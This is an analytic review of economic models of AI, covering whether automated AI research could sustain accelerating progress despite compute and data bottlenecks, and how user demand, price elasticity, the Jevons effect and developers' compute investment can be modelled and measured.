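Even a loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it if research needs several inputs and AI supplies only one, because the others can become bottlenecks. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes compute for experiments as the basis of one of the strongest objections to a self-sustaining loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the available chips limit how many tests AI can run.

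How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. This σ is unrelated to the σ function in the ECI formula.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in a laboratory's research, and AI multiplies the labour by a thousand while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more labour could never take it past double. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and AI labour alone can't keep progress accelerating unless ideas get easier to find over time.

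Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a developer responds to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

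Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of operations. As leading models grow, a test close to full scale needs more compute, and its cost rose faster than wages. Developers nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with people. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

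The two results conflict because they come from different models. Even after allowing for errors in the data, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below 1. Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right.

The data can't settle the matter either, because developers don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The previous section's estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs suggests that research compute was closer to nine times training compute. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, since the method relies on changes over time. But if the true ratio has changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because assuming a fixed ratio implies that the number of possible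 full-scale experiments never changed.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a more optimistic assessment of the shortage. It finds that limited compute and long training runs would slow the loop, but that plausible workarounds exist. Direct evidence would be better, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

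### Human labour and data

People become a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. Developers report that their current systems generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but often fail at complex debugging. Studies of AI-generated research have found good ideas but poor judgement about what is worth pursuing.

The parts of training that AI can't improve can limit its contribution. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, total compute falls by nearly half and algorithmic efficiency nearly doubles. Efficiency can't rise much further until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

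There is less evidence on data, partly because developers publish little about what they spend on it. Filtering the text used in pretraining probably gives a one-time gain. Post-training data could be easier to expand, since AI systems can help build the tasks that developers train their successors on. If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, the strength of the loop depends on whether AI can produce that data.

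### Easy gains that run out

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have already improved algorithms that experts had worked on for years. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this might not lead to lasting acceleration. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick faster but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left is

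h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. If h is 0.4, agents alone will always leave 60% of the apples, however much a developer spends on agents. A developer should therefore pay for agents first and return to people once agents have picked the apples they can reach. People then pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress but doesn't permanently raise the rate of progress.

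This makes an agent's contribution hard to express as a number of researchers. Cunningham and Shetty put the contribution as of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. With either figure, running the agent twice doesn't double the benefit.

Cunningham and Shetty's main example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Agents helped with four recent records, and the two gains that Cunningham and Shetty describe were about 1% each. People had earlier devised a training method that cut the time by 21%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster.

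METR later compared spending on people with spending on an AI agent in the same contest. Human work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars. That fits the model well, although the agent's results come from one run on one small training problem, where people had already found many of the improvements.

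The loop can still sustain itself in this model if picking apples makes the next generation of agents taller and each gain in height brings enough new apples within reach to produce an even larger one. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which nobody knows. An agent's progress between releases is a poor guide to u, because agents can run out of ideas within days and still contribute much more after the next release.

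### Cheaper and more capable AI labour

Many models of the loop measure AI labour as a number of equivalent human researchers. In these models, a developer can make up for an AI system's weaknesses by running more copies. Ord notes that a model of this kind, in which AI already matches human researchers and only gets cheaper to run, describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because developers could also make their systems more intelligent.

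*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of research work AI does per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do. Tadepalli uses "capability" to mean the share of research tasks AI can do at all. That share is called coverage here to distinguish it from the index C.

Coverage and efficiency both have to improve. If coverage stays at 50%, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold at Tadepalli's central value of σ (0.61), because people still have to do the other half. If efficiency doesn't improve, wider coverage spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions, and fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

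The condition for efficiency is that it grows faster than research effort. He combines four estimates into an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and uses staff growth of 0.86 a year for research effort. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He takes the spread of task lengths from METR's tests, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. These figures give a ratio of 3.45, far above the threshold.

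Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Coverage | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

He warns that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about efficiency growth also matters more than uncertainty about all other inputs combined. Estimates of that growth from his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

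Tadepalli's central estimate is above the threshold and Cunningham and colleagues' is below it, but both can be right. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI raise research effort now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth is heading as AI takes over more of it. However, his model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't capture the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. METR's tests may also be a poor guide to the tasks that make up AI research.

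### How quickly the loop can turn

Forecasters can't tell how fast capability will rise just from knowing that the threshold has been passed. In the standard equations, each improvement feeds back immediately, so accelerating growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this result depends on ignoring the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into a year. But if no generation can take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each one adds. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely, because some steps, such as training a large model, take time.

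He considers it particularly plausible that growth will speed up while automation shortens each generation, settle at a faster but steady rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally slow as the systems approach some limit. A rise in growth from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% therefore doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating without limit. For a three-year forecast, the length of a generation could matter as much as the threshold. If each generation takes at least three months, no more than 12 can fit in that period.

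### Narrow and broad capability

The loop depends only on AI getting better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of capability, and only this narrow kind enters the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the systems became only gradually more useful to customers.

If growth in algorithmic efficiency doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 a year, but each unit adds half as much broad capability as before, broad capability grows no faster. This could happen because developers find it easiest to train AI on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding, mathematics and making algorithms faster. Much paid work can't be checked this way, and progress there may depend on data that better algorithms don't provide.

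A narrow acceleration could also mislead anyone watching a capability index. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, even though it has only reached 100% on those tasks. He thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly, so even an infinite time horizon wouldn't show that a system could learn new skills on the job or match people's creativity.

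The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover, say, how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with many kinds of work. Until something like that happens, a production-side model with a feedback loop could correctly forecast a sharp rise in benchmark scores and still greatly overestimate what customers would pay for the new systems.

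## Modelling and measuring what users demand

How much customers will pay for a better AI system depends on which of their tasks it can take over and how much those tasks cost them now. A demand model can therefore start with one user deciding whether to give one task to AI. Adding up these decisions over all tasks and users gives total demand at each price.

### The choice for a single task

Suppose a task costs w to do without AI. An attempt by an AI system costs p, checking the result costs c, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the user notices and does the task the old way. The expected cost with AI is p + c + (1 − q) × w, which is lower than w when

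p + c < q × w

The most the user would pay for an attempt is therefore q × w − c. If checking costs more than q × w, the user wouldn't use AI even if it were free.

Some tasks aren't worth doing by hand. A small shop might like a weekly summary of its competitors' prices but would never pay someone to write one. For a task like this, w is what the result is worth to the user, not what a person would charge. The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure. Undetected errors would further lower what the user would pay.

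Rearranging the condition gives the lowest success rate at which the user would buy, (p + c) / w. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs), similarly gives each customer a "reservation quality", the lowest model quality they will pay for. Better models therefore attract more customers at the same price.

### A demand curve from three tasks

AI developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives representative rates of $30 per million tokens written by a leading model and $1.20 per million written by a small one.

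This example uses a firm with three kinds of task. The figures are invented, and the example leaves out the lower price charged for input text.

| | Sorting emails | Fixing software bugs | Reviewing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost without AI (w) | $0.50 | $60 | $500 |
| Cost of checking (c) | $0.05 | $20 | $150 |
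| Success rate, old model | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Highest price the firm would pay per million tokens, old model | $400 | $20 | None |
| Success rate, new model | 92% | 80% | 50% |
| Highest price the firm would pay per million tokens, new model | $410 | $56 | $100 |

With the old model at $30 per million tokens, the firm uses AI only for emails, buying 10 million tokens a month for $300. If the price fell below $20, it would also use AI for bugs and buy 60 million tokens. It would not use AI for contracts at any price, because a 20% chance of saving $500 is worth $100 and checking costs $150.

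Now suppose the new model replaces the old one at the same price of $30 per million tokens. The firm uses it for all three tasks, buys 80 million tokens and spends $2,400. Its demand curve has shifted outward, meaning it buys more at the same price because the model is more capable.

The total demand curve for a real market looks smooth because it combines millions of tasks with different cut-off prices. How far it shifts when models improve depends on which tasks they could almost do before. Going from 90% to 92% on emails hardly changes what the firm would pay, while going from 20% to 50% on contracts creates a new use. A point on a capability index therefore has no fixed monetary value.

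The firm can also choose between models. Suppose a small model at $1.20 now sorts emails correctly 90% of the time. The leading model's extra two percentage points of accuracy are worth one cent per email, but it costs almost three cents more. The firm switches to the small model for its emails, which cuts their monthly cost from $300 to $12. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes most real queries as similar to these emails, with a price gap between models of about 25-fold and a much smaller quality gap.

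Users also decide how much computation to spend on each task. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, presents a theoretical model in which a buyer divides a budget of tokens between tasks, and extra tokens improve each result with diminishing returns. If the improvement grows with the square root of the tokens, a task worth twice as much gets four times as many tokens. A few valuable tasks could then account for most of a firm's AI use.

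### Price elasticity and the Jevons effect

Spending is price times quantity, so a price cut can raise or lower it. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, halving the price raises the quantity by 41% and spending falls by 29%. If the elasticity is −2, the quantity quadruples and spending doubles. Cheaper AI therefore raises total spending if the elasticity is greater than 1 in magnitude, and lowers it if the elasticity is less than 1.

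The demand of the firm in the example can be elastic or inelastic, depending on the price. With the old model, a price cut from $30 to $15 leads the firm to use the model on the bugs as well, which triples its spending to $900. A second cut, to $7.50, adds no new work and halves spending to $450. An elasticity estimated in one range of prices may therefore be wrong in another.

The case where elasticity is above 1 is known as the Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Similarly, if engineers halve the computation an AI model needs per token and competition halves the price, total computation rises only when users buy more than twice as many tokens, which requires an elasticity above 1.

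Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, argue that when technology executives invoke Jevons, they are really making a claim about AI replacing human work. In their model, buyers divide their spending between AI and people, and AI's share is

α × p^(1−σ) / (1 − α + α × p^(1−σ))

Here p is the price of AI work relative to human work, α is the weight that buyers give to AI work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose AI gets 10% of spending when the prices are equal, and its price then falls tenfold. If σ is 2, AI's share rises to 53%. If σ is 0.5, its share falls to 3%, because buyers pay less for AI but still need people for most of the work. With a fixed total budget, σ is above 1 exactly when the price elasticity is above 1.

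Narayanan and Pace then let σ rise with the logarithm of computation, since more capable systems can replace people more easily. Its value after t years is δ × g × t, where g is the growth rate of computation and δ measures how strongly σ responds to that growth. They suggest a g of about 1, based on algorithmic progress alone, and a δ of about 0.05. At those values, σ reaches 1 in 20 years. If g is instead 2.49 a year, the growth rate of effective compute in the production-side example at the start, σ reaches 1 in eight years.

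Neither number is a good forecast. The δ of 0.05 comes from how quickly a language model's prediction errors fall with more compute, and nobody has shown that replacing people gets easier at the same rate. The more useful result is that if σ stays below 1, AI can't take over the market however cheap it becomes, which is the same problem the firm has with its contracts.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) provides the one direct estimate of σ for the whole economy. Its model, fitted to US data, gives a value of 0.89 for substitution between AI and a combination of skilled labour and equipment. Because this is just below 1, cheaper AI would slightly reduce AI's share of spending. The paper measures AI by its chips, whose quality-adjusted price fell about 27% a year between 2013 and 2024.

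*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating estimates of this kind with caution. A small number of AI developers make most of the investment, so economy-wide data may mainly describe them rather than their customers. Other firms have to reorganise before they can make good use of AI, so they will respond less to falling prices at first than they will later.

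### Time saved and willingness to pay

A modeller could measure willingness to pay by multiplying the hours that AI saves by the user's wage. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) explains why this can be badly wrong. If an AI system makes a task five times faster, the task takes 80% less time, and people do more of it, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls.

He imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours by hand. If the reviews count as eight hours of work, he now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so they aren't worth that much time to him. Their value is the area under his demand curve: the time he would have given up for the first review, plus the smaller amount for the second, and so on.

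The size of the error depends on when the modeller measures how people spend their time. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster, those tasks take up 10% of working time, and the elasticity of substitution between them and other work is 2. Total output rises by 40% if the 10% is their share before AI, but by only 8.7% if it is their share after people have adjusted to AI.

Cunningham compares the problem to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold before the price falls, so the gain looks negligible. Afterwards they might spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, which would have cost their entire income at the old price, so the gain looks enormous. To measure the gain correctly, we would need to know how much gold people would buy at every price in between.

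### Evidence from AI marketplaces

The best estimates of how buyers respond to prices come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies may sell the same open-source model, one that its developer has published for others to run, and they often charge different prices. This lets the researchers compare prices for the same model.

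The estimates come from 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day. Comparing all models on the same day gives a price elasticity of −0.55, which understates the effect of price because better models both cost more and attract more users. Adding a control for each model gives −1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between providers and for daily changes in each model's popularity gives −1.11.

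The standard error of the last estimate is 0.22, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, with the dividing line well inside it. The estimate also measures the response to a single provider's price change, which is narrower than what a demand modeller would want to know. A provider that cuts its price wins customers from others selling the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. If every provider cut its price by the same amount, customers would have no reason to switch, and total use would rise by less. Demirer and colleagues therefore think demand in the whole market is less elastic than the estimate, and that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely.

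The estimate covers only open-source models, because the price of a closed model hardly varies between providers. That leaves out most of the market. Open-source models cost around 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of usage on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something buyers care about, or buyers avoid open-source models for other reasons, such as privacy or poor customer support.

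Willingness to pay for quality varies a lot between uses. On an index from 0 to 1, the models people chose for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those they chose for translation scored 0.32. People paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.17 for translation. They paid only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes can be expensive, so the stakes of a task don't seem to predict its price well. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and large law firms may behave differently.

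Most usage is of models below the frontier. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The usage-weighted median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average input price stayed near $1 per million tokens. As capability got cheaper, customers mostly switched to better models instead of spending less.

*State of AI* (2026), an industry-oriented study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that quality often matters more than cost. It describes overall demand as inelastic, with hobbyists much more sensitive to price than companies doing critical work. Part of its evidence is that people use expensive models heavily, but those models are also better. Without a control for quality, this evidence has the same bias as the estimate of −0.55.

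Some use of a new model replaces use of older ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, drew little use away from rival models and seems to have expanded the market. Demirer and colleagues inferred this from the timing of each release, so anything else that happened in the same weeks could have affected the result. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found a similar contrast between releases and showed that use of a new model stabilises within weeks.

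### Price declines at fixed capability

The task-choice formula requires the price of an attempt at a task. Most published series measure something else, and their results differ enormously. Demirer and colleagues report that the lowest price per token for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 listed prices to build two indices for January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index follows the price of each existing model, while the hedonic index uses an estimate of how price depends on capability to track the price of a fixed level of capability.

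| Series | What it holds fixed | Price of | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | GPT-4's capability, cheapest model | A token | About 32-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, best-value models | A benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Capability, all models in the data | A token | 1.7-fold fall |
| Zhu, matched-model index | The model itself | A token | 1.07-fold fall |
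| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Nothing | A benchmark run | 3- to 18-fold rise |

Part of the disagreement comes from the extra tokens that reasoning models use. If a new model halves the price per token but uses five times as many tokens per task, a per-token price series falls while a per-task series rises to 2.5 times its previous level.

Estimates of price declines also depend on the period and the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues started in April 2024, so they left out the steep early falls. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, they found prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They also followed the models that offered the best value at the time, whereas Zhu's index covers both expensive and cheap models.

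Zhu's two indices differ because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. The matched-model index misses this improvement, which accounts for all of the decline in the hedonic index. Progress also comes in steps, with half of the total change occurring in two months with important releases, February and September 2025. The hedonic index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

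Zhu couldn't establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks. He had token counts from only one point in time, July or August 2026, and had to assume they also applied to earlier months. He cites a study in which Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. His result doesn't contradict theirs, because his data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

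The hedonic figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1.1-fold to a 2.4-fold annual fall. It also depends on the capability scale. Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models had seen the test questions during training. The ranking of models barely changed, but under one statistical method the estimated decline fell by 0.40 in annual log terms, a large change relative to his main estimate of 0.51. This can happen because a hedonic index uses the distances between models as well as their order. Any demand model that attaches a dollar value to an ECI point is sensitive to the scale in the same way.

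More capable frontier models have often cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with more expensive inference. Customers who couldn't spend more per task would therefore have seen roughly half the improvement that the headline scores show.

### Adoption, spending and consumer surplus

Surveys and payment records show how many firms buy AI and how much they spend. Ramp's *AI adoption surges past 50%, and it’s changing the software market* (2026) reports that 50.4% of businesses in the company's transaction data pay for AI. Ramp sells software for managing business spending, so its customers may not be typical. A firm with one $20 subscription also counts the same as one that spends millions.

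Spending per employee is more useful for a demand model. Firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees gives a rough estimate of about $280 billion for firms' total investment in AI, not all of which necessarily goes to the companies that develop models. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of firm-level data, warns that AI datasets measure different things and can lead to different conclusions. Some measure AI use, others measure AI invention, and some miss outsourced work.

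Users also pay less for AI than it is worth to them. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. In the three-task example, the firm pays $2,400 a month for the new model at $30 per million tokens and gets a surplus of $6,500. Emails account for more than half of the surplus but only an eighth of the spending.

Stanford researchers, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, tried to measure this surplus for the United States. According to the blogger stevenc81 in *What AI is actually worth*, they estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024, while its developers earned about $7 billion in US revenue. By April 2026 the researchers had raised their estimate to $172 billion. The blogger argues that the number is probably five to ten times too high, because people value AI much less when someone offers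 them real money. Even then, the 2024 surplus would be about $10 billion to $19 billion, still more than the revenue.

Developers may not be able to collect a large surplus. Competition limits what they can charge, and the small model in the example cut the firm's email bill by 96% while making the sorting only about 2% less valuable. A demand-side model that used total value instead of revenue would therefore forecast too much investment.

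### Why growth in use doesn't reveal the demand curve

AI use has risen while prices have fallen, but the ratio of the two changes is not a price elasticity, because capability changed over the same period. Suppose the firm in the example gets the new model and a price cut from $30 to $25 in the same month, and its use rises from 10 million tokens to 80 million. Attributing the whole increase to price would give an elasticity of about −11. Yet the price cut had no effect, because the firm would have bought 10 million tokens of the old model or 80 million of the new one at either price.

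The same mistake could arise with real data. In the Atlanta Fed's figures, spending per employee rises by 52% in a year, or 0.42 in logarithms. If the price of capability falls by 0.51 in logarithms, as in Zhu's hedonic index, the quantity must rise by 0.93, and the elasticity appears to be −1.8. If the price falls tenfold, the upper figure from Gundlach and colleagues, the elasticity appears to be −1.2. This calculation gives an elasticity above 1 in magnitude whenever spending rises while prices fall, whatever caused the rise, so neither result confirms the Jevons effect.

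AI use also grows as employees learn what AI is good for, managers approve it, and software companies add it to products that people already have. Each of these changes would raise use even if prices and capabilities stayed the same. But they have all happened while prices fell and models improved, so a simple time series can't separate the effects.

Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing providers of the same model on the same day. Their estimate therefore describes only how buyers react within days to small price differences. They acknowledge that firms may take much longer to decide whether and how far to use AI, and that large price falls over several years could still produce a Jevons effect.

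Some of the future demand will come from uses that don't exist yet. Narayanan and Pace give the example of electricity, which was first used mainly for lighting. Later uses became far larger, but many took years to appear. A study of how households responded to the price of electric light could not have measured demand for refrigerators. In *KI ist anders*, the blogger asator quotes a similar point from a later version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues, that outside a few industries, the applications that turn AI models into usable products are still at an early stage.

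Experiments could at least measure demand for uses people already know about. Cunningham suggests making each AI request take slightly longer, for example by requiring a minute of puzzles, and recording which tasks people stop giving to AI. Since capability and awareness would stay the same, any change in use would be a response to the added time. Asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI could also help separate new uses from faster ways of doing old work.

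## From users' spending to developers' investment

To complete the demand-side model, we need to know how much compute developers buy in response to users' demand. In the simplest version, a single developer trains a new AI model each year, sells access to it for a year and then replaces it.

### The investment formula

Suppose the developer's annual revenue is

revenue = V × (A × T)^s

V is the size of the market. It covers everything that affects revenue apart from the quality of the model, such as how many firms have learned to use AI. The exponent s is the elasticity of revenue to effective compute, so 1% more effective compute brings in s% more revenue. (Earlier formulas used s for the number of ECI points per unit of log effective compute. That slope appears here only as its value, 6.5.)

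Compute costs p per unit, so the developer's profit is V(AT)^s − pT. It keeps buying until one more unit adds only as much revenue as it costs:

s × V × A^s × T^(s−1) = p

If s is 0.5, V is 10, and A and p are both 1, revenue is ten times the square root of T. Buying 16 units leaves a profit of 24, buying 25 leaves 25, and buying 36 leaves 24 again, so the developer buys 25. In general,

T = (s × V × A^s / p)^(1/(1−s))

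This only works if s is between 0 and 1. If s were above 1, doubling compute would more than double revenue, and the developer would always want to buy more.

Taking logarithms gives the growth rate of training compute:

g_T = (g_V + s × g_A − g_p) / (1 − s)

The numerator contains three reasons to buy more compute: a growing market, better algorithms and cheaper chips. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the revenue that the extra compute brings in. Suppose s is 0.4 and a larger market justifies 1% more compute. The better model then earns 0.4% more revenue, which justifies another 0.4% of compute. That increase justifies a further 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.67%.

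Multiplying both sides of the developer's condition by T gives p × T = s × revenue, so the developer spends a fixed share of its revenue, s, on training compute. The formula leaves out the cost of inference. If inference takes a constant share of revenue, including it lowers the amount of training compute but doesn't change its growth rate.

### A worked illustration

Let s be 0.4 and let V grow at 0.10 a year. Algorithmic efficiency grows at 1.10, as in the production-side example, and the price of compute changes at −0.30, a fall of 26% a year. Then

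g_T = (0.10 + 0.4 × 1.10 + 0.30) / 0.6 = 1.40

Training compute grows about fourfold a year. Effective compute grows at 2.50, which adds 6.5 × 2.50, or about 16 ECI points a year, and revenue grows at 0.10 + 0.4 × 2.50 = 1.10, so it triples. Small changes in s have large effects:

| s | Training compute, per year | Revenue, per year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 13.9 |
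| 0.4 | 4.1-fold | 3.0-fold | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.7-fold | 5.0-fold | 19.5 |

The middle row fits the growth in developers' training compute, which has been four- to fivefold a year, and in AI companies' revenue, which is about threefold a year in the Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This fit is no evidence for the model, because the only support for setting s to 0.4 is that it reproduces these trends. The price elasticities estimated from AI marketplaces can't replace this value, because they measure how buyers respond to a lower price, while s depends on how they respond to a better model.

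At s = 0.4, one more ECI point raises revenue by about 6%. Researchers could in principle check this by tracking revenue as models improve, but it would be hard to separate the effect of better models from other causes of growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. If its effective compute grew at 2.50 and V at 0.10, s would have to be about 1.0 to explain that increase, and the formula would have no sensible solution. But Anthropic probably also won customers from rivals and sold new products, such as its coding agent Claude Code, so most of the growth may have had little to do with s.

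The price of compute may also fall more slowly than assumed. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes that the hardware cost of an operation falls by 25% a year, or by 10% if the current shortage of memory chips lasts until 2030. Memory makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and contract prices for conventional memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. With a 10% annual fall, the formula gives 2.9-fold growth in training compute instead of fourfold.

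Rents suggest that compute may recently have been even scarcer. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month for a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, or up to $75,000 per chip per year. That is more than twice what Epoch AI estimates an Nvidia H100 costs to buy. The rent also covers power, buildings and networking, and one lease can't establish a market-wide trend, but a rent this high is hard to reconcile with compute getting steadily cheaper for buyers.

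The formula also implies a Jevons effect. The elasticity of T with respect to p is −1 / (1 − s), which is greater than 1 in magnitude for any s between 0 and 1. Cheaper chips therefore always lead the developer to spend more on compute. A modeller who uses this formula has assumed that result, so they can't present it as a finding.

### Competition between developers

With several developers, each one's revenue depends on how its model compares with the others. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a theoretical model around this idea. They treat a trained model as "intelligence capital", an asset that keeps its technical ability but loses value when rivals improve. A developer's market share is

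share = K^θ × e^(−price) / (the same expression summed over all developers)

K is the capability of the developer's model on the paper's scale, and θ measures how much customers care about differences in capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5. If four developers charge the same price and one becomes 10% more capable than the rest, its share rises from 25% to about 30%. If all four become 10% more capable, every share stays at 25%.

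The value of an existing model then falls at the annual rate

depreciation = δ₀ + δ₁ × g + δ₂ × gap

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear on equipment, g is the growth rate of the technological frontier, and the gap is how far the developer is behind the leader, in logarithms. Zhang and Zhang derive δ₁ as 1 + θ × (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of developers, which is about 2.9 with four developers. They set δ₀ at 0.08 and g at 0.10, so a leader that stops investing has a depreciation rate of about 37% a year. They report a baseline of about 23% in their simulation, which doesn't match these parameters. They set δ₂ at 0.6, so a gap of 0.2 adds another 12 percentage points.

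They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. But their frontier grows very slowly by AI standards. If it grew at 1.10 a year, the rate used above for algorithmic efficiency, the same equation would halve the value of an idle developer's model about every 11 weeks. They derived the equation as an approximation for very different conditions, so the 11-week figure can't be taken literally.

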